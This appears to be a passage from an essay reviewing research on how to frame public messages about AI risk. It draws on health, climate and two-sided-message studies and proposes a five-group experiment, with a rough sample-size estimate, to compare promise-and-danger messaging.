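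This evidence applies only partly to AI. A smoker who fears cancer can make herself safer by quitting, even if nobody else does, but no private citizen can make herself safe from superintelligence on her own. She can vote, protest or sign petitions, but whether these work depends on many other people doing the same and on governments responding. Climate change is therefore a better comparison. *Can You Picture It* (2025), an experiment on climate messages with American adults, examined whether the messages' effects depended on people's faith in collective action and in government.

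Health research also gives some support to positive wording. Kristel Gallagher and John Updegraff (2012) combined studies of health messages and found that describing what people gain from a healthy habit encouraged prevention, such as exercising or giving up smoking, slightly more than describing what they lose without it. These messages were about the benefits of taking a precaution. The equivalent for AI would be messages about the benefits of regulation or safety research, not the benefits of AI itself.

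### Promise and danger in one message

None of these AI studies compared a message about both promise and danger with a message about each alone. Bengio, Amodei and many other researchers give the combined message, that AI could do enormous good and could also end in catastrophe. The dissertation experiment came closest to testing it, but its hopeful article was about ways to reduce the danger, not about benefits such as cured diseases or greater wealth. Hoes and Gilardi showed headlines about benefits and headlines about catastrophe to separate groups. Hou and colleagues and the Harvard survey covered only the danger.

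The hopeful and worrying halves of a combined message may weaken each other. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (2000), when Melissa Finucane and colleagues described the benefits of technologies such as nuclear power as high, many participants also came to think that the risks were low, although the text had not mentioned risk. If AI works the same way, a paragraph about curing cancer could weaken the warning that follows it, and a warning could make the promised cure seem less believable. This is plausible for ordinary readers, because Brauner and colleagues found a strong negative correlation between the German public's views of AI's risks and benefits. It seems less likely for experts, whose views of the two were much more loosely connected.

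Mentioning AI's benefits might make a warning about it more credible, because the speaker does not sound opposed to technology. Research on two-sided messages, which include arguments against their own conclusion, partly supports this. Daniel O'Keefe's *How to Handle Opposing Arguments in Persuasive Messages* (1999) combined studies on many subjects and found that two-sided messages were more persuasive than one-sided ones if they answered the opposing arguments, but less persuasive if they only mentioned them.

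The comparison needs care because AI's benefits are an argument against slowing down, not against the claim that AI is dangerous. A writer who calls for a pause and mentions cures for disease has raised an objection to her own proposal. O'Keefe's result suggests that she should answer it, perhaps by explaining that the cures will still be possible in five years. It is less clear that the result applies to a writer who only wants readers to understand that AI is dangerous, because she has no such objection to answer.

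*Can You Picture It* shows how a direct test could work. The researchers depicted a good climate future, a bad one, or both, and measured the effects on people's hope, fear, silent objections to the message and intention to act. They found that positive messages had risks as well as benefits. An experiment on AI could use the same groups and add a control group that read about something else, but it would need to measure hope and worry on separate scales. Half of those who read the combined message should get the danger first and half the promise first, because the order may affect the mood people are left in. In the film *The AI Doc*, for example, relief follows fear.

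Such a test would have to be fairly large. Suppose that answers on a five-point scale typically vary by about one point from person to person, and that the average answer after the combined message differs by 0.1 points from the average after the warning alone. An experiment would need about 1,600 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting this difference. Five groups (a control group, one for each half of the message alone, and one for each order of the combined message) would require about 8,000 people, which is fewer than Hoes and Gilardi recruited in five months.
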